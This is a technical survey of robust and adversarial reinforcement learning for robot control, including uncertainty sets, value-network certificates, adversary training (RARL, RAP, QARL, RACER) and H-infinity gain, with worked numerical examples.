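Optimal transport sets avoid the problem with deterministic dynamics because they limit how far the next state may move. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) let a learned model's prediction shift by up to a fixed radius in any direction. The radius adds up angles and speeds, and they don't translate it into a change of mass or friction. They tuned it by raising it until performance in the nominal simulator collapsed, then adjusting the method to compensate.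 A radius chosen this way reflects how much pessimism the controller tolerates but doesn't estimate how far the real machine may differ from the model. Their formula limits the shift to $r^2$, but their settings list $r$ as 0.06 for a hopping robot, so it is unclear whether the true limit is 0.06 or 0.0036.

Other researchers choose uncertainty sets that make the worst case easy to compute. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several families of such sets. Under *R-contamination*, the adversary may replace the next state with any state at all, with probability $R$. The worst-case expected value of the next state is then $1-R$ times the nominal average plus $R$ times the lowest value of any state. Under *d-rectangularity*, the transitions depend linearly on a small number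 of features and the adversary can change only the factors that those features multiply, so the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of states. However, R-contamination includes jumps that no machine can make, such as a standing robot being upside down a fraction of a second later, and d-rectangularity requires features in which the dynamics really are linear.

### Computing the minimum

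The theory requires the exact minimum over the set, or at least a lower bound. Kim and Sreenath use the formula from the previous section, which reduces the relative-entropy problem to a search over one number, here $\eta = 1/\beta$. A larger $\eta$ puts more weight on bad outcomes. Because the formula takes a maximum over $\eta$, any $\eta$ gives a number at or below the true worst case, so a poor choice can only make the target too pessimistic, which is safe for a certificate. Solving for the best $\eta$ at every state and action is slow, so they train a network, AdvNet, to predict it, then adjust the prediction by bisection to fit the budget $\epsilon$, the radius of the set. They also prove that an error of $\delta$ in $\eta$ changes the target by at most a constant times $\delta^2$.

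The average over next states, which stands inside a logarithm in the formula, causes more trouble. The method estimates it from a handful of sampled next states, and Kim and Sreenath show that sampling makes the result too high on average. The plant from the previous section shows by how much. Its cautious action keeps the plant running with a nominal probability of 0.97, and the relative-entropy set extends down to 0.95. Suppose that each update draws ten next states from the nominal model. About 74 per cent of such batches contain no trip, and for them the formula returns the full value of a running plant, as though there were no risk. A learner that fits its values to these targets by least squares settles on their average, even if it finds the best $\eta$ for every batch:

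| How the target treats the next states | Value of the running plant |
| --- | --- |
| Average over the nominal model | 12.7 |
| Relative-entropy formula on ten samples | 11.5 |
| Exact minimum over the set | 10.3 |
| Lowest of ten samples | 3.3 |

The learner would report 11.5 for a plant whose worst-case return is 10.3. Kim and Sreenath derive a correction that subtracts a margin that grows with fewer samples, but their published algorithm omits it from the target. They reject the lowest sampled value because putting all the weight on one of ten samples gives a relative entropy of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and the plant's uncertainty set allows only about 0.006.

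Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, avoid the logarithm. Their method, robust fitted Q-iteration, learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions. Its target is

$$y = r + \gamma\big( -(g - V')_+ + (1-\rho)\, g \big)$$

where $V'$ is the value of the recorded next state according to the previous round's network, $g$ is a second learned function of the state and action, and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. Averaged over next states, with the best possible $g$, the bracket equals the expected value that is left after an opponent moves a share $\rho$ of the probability from the best outcomes to an outcome worth nothing. For the plant, $\rho = 0.02$ lowers the probability of running on from 0.97 to 0.95, so the set has the same lower end as before. Any other $g$ gives a lower average, again the safe direction. For a fixed $g$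 the bracket is a plain average, so a single recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate, and the inflation in the table does not occur unless $g$ overfits the data.

The method can still go wrong where data are missing. *ORVIT* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026), a paper on learning robust policies through interaction, places it among the approaches that assume the recorded data cover the unknown optimal policy. Few practitioners can check this assumption before they know that policy.

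### Repeating the update through a network

A network adds a fitting step after each robust Bellman update, and that step can undo the contraction and move value estimates farther apart. In a textbook example, two states both lead to the second one, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. A network with a single weight $w$ gives the first state the value $w$ and the second the value $2w$. The exact update sets both values to $2\gamma w$, and the least-squares fit to those targets sets the weight to $1.2\gamma w$. At a discount factor of 0.95, the weight grows by 14 per cent each round.

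Mankowitz and colleagues prove the contraction for their own version of the robust Bellman operator, which also penalises abrupt changes of policy, but they prove it for value functions that store one number per state. They then bound the effect of fitting errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap, over all states and all rounds, between the exact update and the values that the learner stores. After $N$ rounds, the greedy policy $\pi_N$ satisfies

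$$\|V^* - V^{\pi_N}\| \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}\|V^* - V_0\|$$

where $V^*$ is the best worst-case value, $V_0$ the initial guess, and the bars denote the largest difference at any state. Their experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the first term $19{,}800\,\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound carries information only if $\varepsilon$ stays below about 0.005 at every state in every round. Training minimises an average squared error over recorded states, and a small average says little about the largest error.

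Values from a process that fails to converge can still provide a certificate if they pass the inequality test from the previous section.

### The value network is an estimate, not a bound

For a fixed policy, that test requires each state's value to be at most the worst-case sum of reward and discounted next value. Squared-error training leaves a network's value above its target at some states and below it at others. For the running plant, the value must be at most 10.256, and a well-trained network might return 10.2, which passes, or 10.3, which fails.

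A network that fails the test can still yield a lower bound if its value exceeds the right-hand side of the inequality by at most $e$ at every state. Subtracting a constant $c$ from all values lowers the left-hand side by $c$ and the right-hand side by only $\gamma c$. The inequality therefore holds everywhere when $c = e/(1-\gamma)$, and the lowered network is a valid certificate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an excess of 0.05 lowers the guaranteed return by 5 points.

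The hard part is bounding $e$. The bound must hold over a continuous region of states, with a true minimum over the uncertainty set at each state, but training measures errors only at sampled states. Ghosh and colleagues describe an *information deficit* that makes this worse in robust problems. The worst-case dynamics lead to states the agent rarely visits in the training environment, so the network has little data at the states that determine the worst case.

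Some published evidence for robustness relies on the value network. Kim and Sreenath plot its estimates for a simulated walking robot while scaling one physical parameter at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value, and conclude that their method leaves no blind spots in that range. The plots would look the same if the network overestimated the value at some settings, so the measured returns are better evidence. In tests over the same range with five random seeds, the method's returns stayed high at extreme settings, where returns fell more under ordinary training, domain randomisation and a learned force adversary.

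They also tested a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a flexible cable, with the load and the cable length both twice the largest values in training. In flights that did not crash, the average tracking error was 9.4 centimetres, against 14.6 for domain randomisation. The method had no crashes in 20 episodes, which is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true crash rate of up to 14 per cent. The crash rates of 12 and 16 per cent reported for two other methods can't come from 20 episodes, because each crash would add 5 percentage points. Kim and Sreenath note that holding the mass and cable length fixed during each episode tests a shift in conditions rather than the rectangular uncertainty of the theory.

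### Where the optimiser stops

Value iteration on a finite problem has a known error bound after any number of rounds. Deep RL training stops when its budget runs out, and the policy network only approximates the best response to the value network. Stopping early and approximating mainly reduce performance, because a proof about a trained policy does not require the policy to be optimal. However, finishing training is not evidence that the learner reached the robust optimum.

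Herremans and colleagues leave the trained policy unchanged and add pessimism when the controller runs. At every step, a planner tries out action sequences in a learned model of the dynamics. After each predicted step, gradient descent shifts the predicted state within the allowed radius to lower the value network's estimate. The controller then acts on the sequence that does best under these shifts.

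This changes the minimum in two ways. Gradient descent finds a local minimum, which may be higher than the true one. The value network comes from ordinary training, so it estimates the return when nothing goes wrong later. The calculation amounts to one application of the robust Bellman operator if the planner looks one step ahead, but not if it looks 40 steps ahead, the horizon the hopping robot needed. A longer horizon makes the estimate more pessimistic but not necessarily closer to the true worst case. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge a "lack of formal guarantees" and argue that states which are disastrous in the nominal model, such as an unrecoverable fall, are usually disastrous in the worst case too.

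The tests used a hopping robot and a two-joint arm, with five trained policies and 20 episodes for each. In every test with changed mass, friction, damping or gearing, the planner reduced the loss of performance. On the arm, planning without pessimism accounted for much of the gain. The planner stops looking ahead when several learned models disagree about the next state. Without this rule, it did worse on the arm than the original policy. On the hopping robot, planning 20 steps ahead took 0.09 seconds per decision on a fast graphics card, or about 11 decisions a second, and the listed setting for that robot is 40 steps. A certificate for this controller would have to cover the planner and the learned models as well as the policy network.

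### A theorem about an algorithm is not a certificate for a policy

A certificate for return gives a number $L$ for one finished policy. Most theorems on robust reinforcement learning instead show that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, an algorithm probably produces a policy close to the best possible one.

Ghosh and colleagues give a clear example. Their learner interacts with an unknown environment for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. For each state and action, the uncertainty set contains every distribution within a chi-squared distance $\sigma$ of the true one. *Regret* is the sum, over episodes, of the gap between the best achievable worst-case return and that of the policy in use. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

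$$\text{Regret}(K) = \tilde O\big(\sqrt{H^4(1+\sigma)SAK}\big)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. It follows that $\tilde O(H^5(1+\sigma)SA/\varepsilon^2)$ steps are enough to obtain a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, if the learner finally picks one of its $K$ policies at random. They also prove that some problems force every algorithm to incur regret of the same order, so the result is close to the best possible.

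The theorem does not give $L$. We cannot work out a policy's worst-case return from knowing that it is within 1 point of the best unless we also know the best. The theorem's probability refers to the training process, and a third party who receives only the finished policy cannot check how the data were generated.

The bound is also too large to be practical. Ghosh and colleagues tested their algorithm on a gambling problem with 20 states and on Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 squares with four possible moves. It had lower regret than an ordinary method and an earlier robust one. With $H = 40$, $\sigma = 0.05$ and all hidden factors set to 1, the formula gives about 7 billion steps to come within 1 point of the best return on Frozen Lake. The plotted runs last 2,000 episodes, or 80,000 steps. For relative-entropy sets, the bound contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which has about 1,390 digits at $H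 = 40$. Such theorems show how the data needed grows with problem size, but they can't certify the policy from a particular run.

Alongside its optimistic estimates, the algorithm computes something close to a certificate, a second table that lies below the best achievable worst-case value with high probability. It does this by subtracting a penalty at every state and action, which shrinks as visits accumulate. With the unspecified constants set to 1, the penalty on Frozen Lake exceeds the largest possible return until a state and action have occurred more than 100 million times at the same step of an episode. Training for 2,000 episodes allows at most 2,000 such visits, so the lower table would stay at zero, which is a valid but useless bound. A smaller penalty would give a more useful bound, but someone would first have to prove that the bound still holds.

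The guarantee that accompanies Kim and Sreenath's deep method has the same character. Their training replaces the worst-case distribution over states with a computable substitute, and they bound the resulting error, up to constants, by

$$c_1\sqrt{\kappa} + c_2\sqrt{\epsilon} + c_3 K^{-1/2} + c_4 N^{-1/2} + c_5\delta^2$$

where $N$ is the number of samples. More simulators, more samples and a better $\eta$ shrink the last three terms. The first two grow with the budgets, so the approximation becomes less reliable as the designer asks for more robustness. Without values for the constants, nobody can turn the expression into a number for a given policy.

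Safety limits can invalidate another step of the argument. A common way to impose a limit, such as a maximum energy use, is to add it to the reward with an adjustable weight and tune the weight until the policy respects the limit. In an ordinary MDP, under mild conditions, this weighted problem has the same optimal value as the original. Ma and colleagues construct a robust MDP with two states, two actions and one uncertain probability in which the two values differ. They note that methods based on weights may still converge to the right answer, but the usual proof no longer applies. They prove that their own algorithm, which uses no weights, converges to a nearly optimal policy that respects the limits in the worst case. The proof requires finitely many states and actions and assumes that the robust value of any policy is computable. Computing that value for a neural network policy on a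 continuous system remains an unsolved problem.

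## How does adversarial training work, and does it find the worst case?

In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, searches for the worst case by disturbing the robot while the controller learns its task.

### Forces as a stand-in for modelling errors

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, RARL, which treats modelling errors as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, an additional force acts on the robot's feet, against the direction of motion. The designer therefore lets the adversary push the robot at chosen points instead of listing every constant that might be wrong. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. On the half-cheetah, a flat robot with two legs, it pushes the torso and both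 feet.

At every step both networks observe the same state and act at the same time. The controller receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. If $J(\mu,\nu)$ is the expected return when controller $\mu$ meets adversary $\nu$, the two networks play a *zero-sum game* with the objective

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\mu,\nu)$$

Training alternates between the players:

1. Freeze the adversary, run the robot many times with both networks acting, and update the controller to increase its return.
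2. Freeze the controller, collect new runs, and update the adversary to lower that return.
3. Repeat. Pinto and colleagues used 500 iterations for most robots.

The adversary has to keep learning, because a controller that trains against a fixed adversary can learn to cancel its particular pushes.

The designer limits the adversary's force. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues expect a higher limit to expose the controller to a worse fraction of the possible runs. They warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the controller from doing its task. The limit is therefore set partly to keep training workable, and the method does not tie it to how far the real robot may differ from the simulator. Pinto and colleagues report better performance under changed mass and friction, but that result does not show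 whether the adversary found the worst case.

### Perturbing the action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the controller's action, which requires no special access to the simulator. In their probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability $\alpha$, like an occasional shove. In their noisy version, the system executes a blend of the controller's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$:

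$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

This resembles a constant interfering force, such as extra weight. For the rod on a motor, let $\alpha = 0.2$. If the adversary always chooses the exact opposite of the controller's push $u$, the motor delivers $0.8u - 0.2u = 0.6u$. The adversary can therefore imitate any motor that delivers 60 to 100 per cent of each push, including the weak motor that made the rod fall with $k = 1.5$.

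Tessler and colleagues show that the probabilistic version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, and that some deterministic policy is optimal. With finitely many states, they solve it by alternately computing the exact best controller against the current adversary and improving the adversary by looking one step ahead. This procedure converges for the same reason as robust value iteration, so in this setting it provably finds the worst case. The proof does not cover their deep learning version, which replaces the exact steps with network training.

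### What a solution of the game would guarantee

Suppose that training ends with a controller $\mu^*$ and an adversary $\nu^*$ in *Nash equilibrium*, which means that neither could do better by changing alone. For the adversary this means

$$J(\mu^*,\nu) \ge J(\mu^*,\nu^*) \quad\text{for every allowed } \nu$$

If training reaches an equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$, the final training score $J(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ is a lower bound on the controller's return against every allowed adversary, so it can serve as a certificate for return. This guarantee requires only that the adversary is a *best response* to the finished policy, meaning that no allowed adversary lowers the return further. The equilibrium condition on the controller concerns only whether its policy is optimal, and the guarantee does not require this.

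The bound applies to a real machine only if some allowed adversary can reproduce the mismatch between training and the machine, or do at least as much damage. The guarantee also requires the adversary to be a best response, and an exact equilibrium ensures only this second condition.

### Mismatches that the adversary cannot imitate

Even a perfect adversary can miss the real problem, as the rod example shows. Suppose an adversary can add up to one degree to the tilt in either direction at every step, so that with $k = 1.5$ the next tilt is $0.5x + w$, where $w$ lies between −1 and 1. The most damaging adversary always pushes in the direction of the tilt, but a rod that starts one degree off upright still never tilts by more than two degrees. Suppose, however, that the real rod has a growth factor of 2.6 where training assumed 2. The error acts like a push of $0.6x$, which exceeds the adversary's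 limit once the tilt passes 1.67 degrees. Starting from one degree, the real rod's tilt grows by 10 per cent a step even with no adversary, passes two degrees at the eighth step, and keeps growing.

Raising the force limit would help only up to a point, because no fixed limit can match an error that grows with the state. Like a rectangular uncertainty set, a force adversary can also be too pessimistic, because it may push left at one step and right at the next.

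Action perturbations have a different gap, since a motor command cannot change the friction under a foot. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, note that the noisy version covers only changes in dynamics that a change in the action can simulate. This does not restrict the rod example, where the motor acts directly on the only state variable, but a walking robot has many more state variables than motors.

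### Games without a fixed solution

RARL looks for one controller network and one adversary network in equilibrium, and such a pair may not exist. For example, suppose a vehicle is heading straight for a post. The controller and the adversary each choose a steering command between −1 and 1, the vehicle executes the average (the noisy version with $\alpha = 0.5$), and the reward is the square of the executed steering, so swerving either way is good. If the controller picks a fixed command, the adversary can choose the opposite, and the reward is 0. If the controller tosses a coin between −1 and 1, and the adversary cannot see the result, the expected reward is at least 0.25. Tessler and colleagues prove more generally that a random policy can be strictly better than any deterministic one in the noisy version.

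Alternating training keeps cycling here if each player finds its best reply to a fixed opponent. The controller steers to 1, the adversary replies with −1, the controller switches to −1, and the adversary switches to 1. The score is 1 after each of the controller's turns and 0 after each of the adversary's. Recording the score after the controller's turn would therefore give 1 for a policy whose worst-case return is 0.

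The order of the maximum and the minimum matters in this example when both players use fixed commands, because an adversary that has to commit first cannot push the reward below 0.25. Pinto and colleagues assume that the order makes no difference. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out that the two orders generally give different values for neural network policies. They argue that the controller should be treated as the first mover, since designers choose a policy before it faces real conditions.

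### Gradient steps that stop in the wrong place

Even where an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. The return is neither concave in the controller's weights nor convex in the adversary's, so a point where both gradients vanish need not be the best reply for either player. Kamalaruban and colleagues show this with a game that has one parameter $\theta$ for the controller and one parameter $\omega$ for the adversary, both between −2 and 2:

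$$f(\theta,\omega) = \theta\omega - \theta^2\omega^2$$

The equilibrium is $\theta = \omega = 0$, with a score of 0. If the product $\theta\omega$ starts above 0.5, gradient training in the limit of very small steps provably converges to a non-equilibrium point where the product is 0.5.

For example, if both parameters start at 0.79, training ends near $\theta = 0.5$ and $\omega = 1$, with a score of 0.25. At this $\theta$, the adversary could lower the score to −2 by moving to $\omega = -2$. Instead, it has stopped at its worst possible reply, the $\omega$ that gives the highest score. The slope there is zero, so gradient steps don't move it.

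Kamalaruban and colleagues also show that using exact second derivatives does not solve the problem. They propose searching for probability distributions over controllers and adversaries, which leads to a method that adds random noise to every update. In their examples, the noise moves training away from the false stopping points on average. However, the practical algorithm returns one averaged set of weights for each player, not a distribution. Their proof concerns games with two parameters, so it is still an open question how often real robot tasks contain these false stopping points.

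### One adversary or several

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, by Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, illustrates the single-adversary problem with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the adversary's policy is deterministic, the robot learns which way the wind blows in each state and leans against it. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall. A very random adversary is no better, because its gusts cancel out over time. Neither adversary prepares the robot for a strong, persistent wind that could come from either side.

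Researchers tested whether policies stay robust against adversaries they did not train with. They trained policies and adversaries from different random seeds, then swapped the adversaries between runs, with 20 trials per pairing. Policies scored well against the adversary they had trained with and far worse against adversaries from other seeds. All the adversaries obeyed the same limits, so a policy's score against its own adversary at the end of training was not a lower bound on its return under those limits.

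Their remedy, RAP, trains several adversaries at once. It draws one at random at the start of each run, and each adversary learns only from the runs it is drawn for. If the controller adapts too closely to one adversary, another can exploit the weakness. Policies trained with three adversaries held up under the same swaps. However, the test makes these policies look better because each score is an average over the three adversaries of a seed, which can hide a damaging one, and because the swapped adversaries had learned to beat other policies.

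Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the simulated dynamics with no adversary present. One test used a grid of mass and friction values, and the other used eight held-out tasks with extreme friction on different combinations of body parts. Domain randomisation trained directly on the grid's ranges. The table gives average returns over ten seeds.

| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
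| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, grid | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, grid | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, grid | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A single adversary made almost no difference on the grid. On the hopper it lowered the return slightly but nearly doubled the held-out score. Three adversaries did better than one in every comparison. Domain randomisation scored highest on the hopper and the ant but did badly on the half-cheetah, where it had learned to favour low friction at the expense of everything else. With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, it became the most robust method there too. These scores are averages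 over conditions, so they are little evidence of performance in the worst one.

On the hopper's held-out tasks, the return rose as the number of adversaries increased to three and then roughly declined, possibly because a fixed amount of training data left less for each adversary. Training against a population also changes the objective to the controller's average return over the adversaries, each of which has at best found its own local worst case. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation of why populations help.

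### Training a fresh adversary against a frozen policy

Swapping adversaries is a weak test because none of them has learned to exploit the policy being tested. A stronger test freezes the finished policy and trains a new adversary against it. The frozen policy is part of the new adversary's environment, so the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The policy's return against this adversary is still only an upper bound on its worst-case return, but usually a much tighter one than the training score.

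Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on six simulated robots. They froze each policy, trained an adversary against it for 200 episodes with the standard algorithm SAC (soft actor-critic), and repeated the experiment five times. RARL and RAP both had poor worst-case returns. On the inverted pendulum, the RAP policy balanced the pole against its training adversaries but failed against the newly trained one.

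RARL and RAP trained for only 1,000 episodes in this comparison, so some of their failures may be due to too little training. Curi and colleagues attribute the poor results to the amount of data the two methods need. But a policy trained too little to withstand a new adversary could still perform well against the one it trained with, as the pendulum result shows.

Their alternative, RH-UCRL, comes closer to a certificate than the other methods here. It learns a model of the dynamics together with an error band that should contain the true next state. Let $M$ be the set of all dynamics inside the band. For each candidate policy $\pi$, the algorithm looks for

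$$L = \min_{\nu}\ \min_{f \in M} J(f,\pi,\nu)$$

where $J(f,\pi,\nu)$ is the return under dynamics $f$. If $M$ contains the true dynamics, $L$ is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case return, and the algorithm outputs the policy with the largest $L$. Curi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this policy comes close to the best possible one.

The proof assumes that the error band holds for all states and actions at once and that the learner solves both minimisations exactly. The experiments use networks to search for the minima, and stopping the search too early makes $L$ too high. The researchers calibrate the band on held-out data, which checks it only on average, not for every state and action. The resulting number is therefore an estimate of a lower bound.

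The theorem's data requirement is also discouraging, because its regret bound contains a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. If a small difference between two states stays about the same size after one simulated step, $C$ is at least 2, and the factor exceeds $10^{30}$ for a 100-step episode.

On the same frozen-policy test, RH-UCRL generally had the highest worst-case returns, and it was the only method whose policy kept the inverted pendulum upright.

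### Weakening the adversary to make training work

Many later methods start from the observation that a full-strength adversary prevents the controller from learning. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) describe how an adversary that acts at random is easy to learn against but adds little robustness, while a fully rational one adds more robustness but is hard to learn against. Their objective includes a term that rewards the adversary for randomness, weighted by a *temperature*. At a high temperature the adversary acts almost at random, and as the temperature approaches zero it favours only the most damaging actions.

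QARL starts at a high temperature and lowers it during training, but only while the controller's expected return stays above a chosen threshold. This is a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly difficult problems. An earlier method, curriculum adversarial training (CAT), instead raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule.

Huang and colleagues reward the adversary both for lowering the controller's return and for leaving conditions in which another policy could do well. A third network, trained in the same conditions, estimates how well a policy could do. When the two rewards have equal weight, the adversary maximises the controller's *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the controller's own. This discourages the adversary from creating tasks that no policy can solve.

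Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present RACER in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. The method penalises the adversary whenever the robot is in a risky state, for example when its torso is too low. The adversary's reward becomes $-(r + R(s))$, where $R(s)$ measures the risk in state $s$. They describe the result as "informationally efficient" rather than maximally destructive. A separate term keeps the controller's two value networks from disagreeing too much.

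A hypothetical adversary with three possible disturbances shows what these changes do to the objective. The risk penalty is the total over a run.

| Disturbance | Controller's return | Best return any policy could get | Risk penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knock the robot over | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Strong side wind | 200 | 900 | 100 |
| Light drag | 500 | 600 | 0 |

The worst-case adversary knocks the robot over, and the robot scores 0. An adversary that maximises regret picks the side wind, where the regret is 700 and the robot scores 200. RACER's adversary also picks the side wind, because its loss there is 300, compared with 600 for knocking the robot over and 500 for light drag. With QARL at a temperature of 200, the adversary mixes all three disturbances, and the robot's average score is 79.

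None of these scores is a lower bound on the worst case, and the training objective is no longer the worst case either. QARL returns to the original game if its temperature falls to almost zero, and CAT does so if the force reaches its full limit. But QARL's temperature stops falling if the controller cannot stay above the threshold, and training then ends with a weakened adversary. In RACER and the regret version, the adversary keeps its altered goal to the end. A regret objective makes sense where some conditions are hopeless and preparing for them wastes effort. A buyer who needs to know whether the robot can fall still has to consider the first row of the table.

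The weaker adversaries seem to help learning. Reddi and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to cross a maze while an adversary blew wind at it. RARL settled on a poor policy, while QARL found a gait that anchors one leg to the ground. Over 15 control tasks, QARL performed 4.2 per cent better on average than ordinary SAC training, while the four adversarial baselines performed 5.7 to 18 per cent worse. Reddi and colleagues say they tested performance against a fresh adversary, but they attribute the baselines' lower scores to a loss of nominal performance, so it is unclear whether the SAC policies also faced an attack.

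The RACER experiments also included new adversaries trained solely to lower the return of frozen policies. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over five seeds.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
| Noisy updates (Kamalaruban and colleagues) | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
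| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0 |
| Ordinary SAC, no attack | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498 ± 0 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but the evidence for a real advantage is weak. On Walker-Run it leads QARL by 46 points, about 1.6 times the standard error of that difference, and on Hopper-Stand the spread between seeds is as large as the mean. RARL, the oldest method in the table, does about as well as QARL on most tasks.

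The last row, for ordinary SAC, is the only one scored without an attack. Wu, Zhang and colleagues explain that ordinary SAC has no adversary, but a tester could still freeze its policy and train an adversary against it. Without that comparison, the table cannot show that any of the five methods produced policies that are harder to attack than ordinary ones. On Cartpole-Balance, for example, RARL, QARL and RACER score the same under attack as SAC does without one. Their policies may resist every allowed disturbance, or the newly trained adversaries may have been too weak to do harm.

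## What does H-infinity control certify, and what is left when a learner borrows its objective?

A score against a learned adversary bounds the worst case only if no allowed adversary could do more harm, and adversarial training provides no general way to check that. H-infinity control, which inspired adversarial training, provides one for linear systems by computing the effect of the worst disturbance exactly. A third party can check the result with a few lines of arithmetic.

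### The gain of a closed loop

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use a system with a single state variable, small enough to work through by hand:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t$$

The state $x$, like the tilt of the rod on a motor, grows at every step if the controller does nothing. The action is $u$, and the disturbance $w$ stands for everything the model leaves out. The policy is again one number, $K$, with $u = -Kx$. Here $K$ has to be negative because the action enters the equation with a minus sign. In the closed loop, each step multiplies the state by $2.7 + 0.45K$ and then adds the effect of the disturbance.

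The cost at each step is $x^2 + u^2$. The sum of these costs over a run is the *output energy*, and the sum of $w^2$ is the *disturbance energy*. The *H-infinity gain* is the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy that any disturbance can produce when the run starts at $x = 0$. Engineers usually quote its square root:

$$G(K) = \sup_{w \ne 0} \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (x_t^2 + u_t^2)}{\sum_t w_t^2}}$$

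Here "sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that no disturbance can exceed. For a stable loop with one state variable, it has a simple formula:

$$G(K) = \frac{0.15\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1-|2.7+0.45K|}$$

With $K = -4.6$, for example, the loop multiplies the state by 0.63 at each step. Under a constant push of $w = 1$, the state settles 0.41 from zero, where the square root of the cost is 1.91. Holding the push long enough brings the ratio arbitrarily close to 1.91, and no disturbance gives a higher ratio than that. With $K = -6.6$ the factor is −0.27, so the state changes sign at every step and the worst disturbance also alternates in sign.

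| $K$ | Factor on the state per step | Cost from $x = 1$, undisturbed | H-infinity gain | Below 1.44? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 36.7 | 1.91 | no |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 48.1 | 1.37 | yes |

Without disturbances, both loops settle to zero, and the first has 24 per cent lower cost. A designer who looked only at nominal return would choose the first.

### Charging the adversary for its pushes

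The limit of 1.44 comes from Zhang and colleagues' version of the game between controller and adversary. Pinto and colleagues capped the force that their adversary could apply. In the H-infinity game the adversary may push as hard as it likes, but it pays a price of $\lambda^2$ for each unit of disturbance energy. The controller minimises, and the adversary maximises, the net cost

$$\sum_t \left(x_t^2 + u_t^2 - \lambda^2 w_t^2\right)$$

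In the example, the penalty per unit of disturbance energy is 2.0736, so $\lambda = 1.44$. With $K = -4.6$, the gain is 1.91, so a unit of disturbance energy can produce up to 3.64 units of output energy. This exceeds the penalty, so the adversary can raise the net cost without limit by using larger disturbances. With $K = -6.6$, a unit produces at most 1.88, which is less than the penalty. Starting from $x = 1$, the adversary can still exploit the system's existing motion, but it can only raise the cost from 48.1 to 54.1.

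Penalizing the adversary's energy, rather than capping its force, also removes the weakness that the rod example exposed. The adversary can then push in proportion to the state, as an error in the growth factor does.

Lee and Lee (2025) explain in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* that minimising the gain directly is often difficult, so designers usually choose an acceptable limit and look for a controller that meets it. In the example, any $K$ between −8.22 and −3.78 stabilises the undisturbed loop, but only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 keep the gain below 1.44. The equilibrium of the game, $K \approx -5.50$, has a gain of 1.08. $K = -6$ cancels the state in a single step and has the lowest possible gain, 0.91, so no $K$ can meet a limit of 0.9.

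### The bounded real lemma as a check

With several state variables, there is no such short formula. The *bounded real lemma* replaces it with a search for a matrix, which in the example is a single number $P$. The loop is stable with a gain below $\lambda$ if and only if some positive $P$ satisfies

$$P x_{t+1}^2 - P x_t^2 \;<\; \lambda^2 w_t^2 - (x_t^2 + u_t^2)$$

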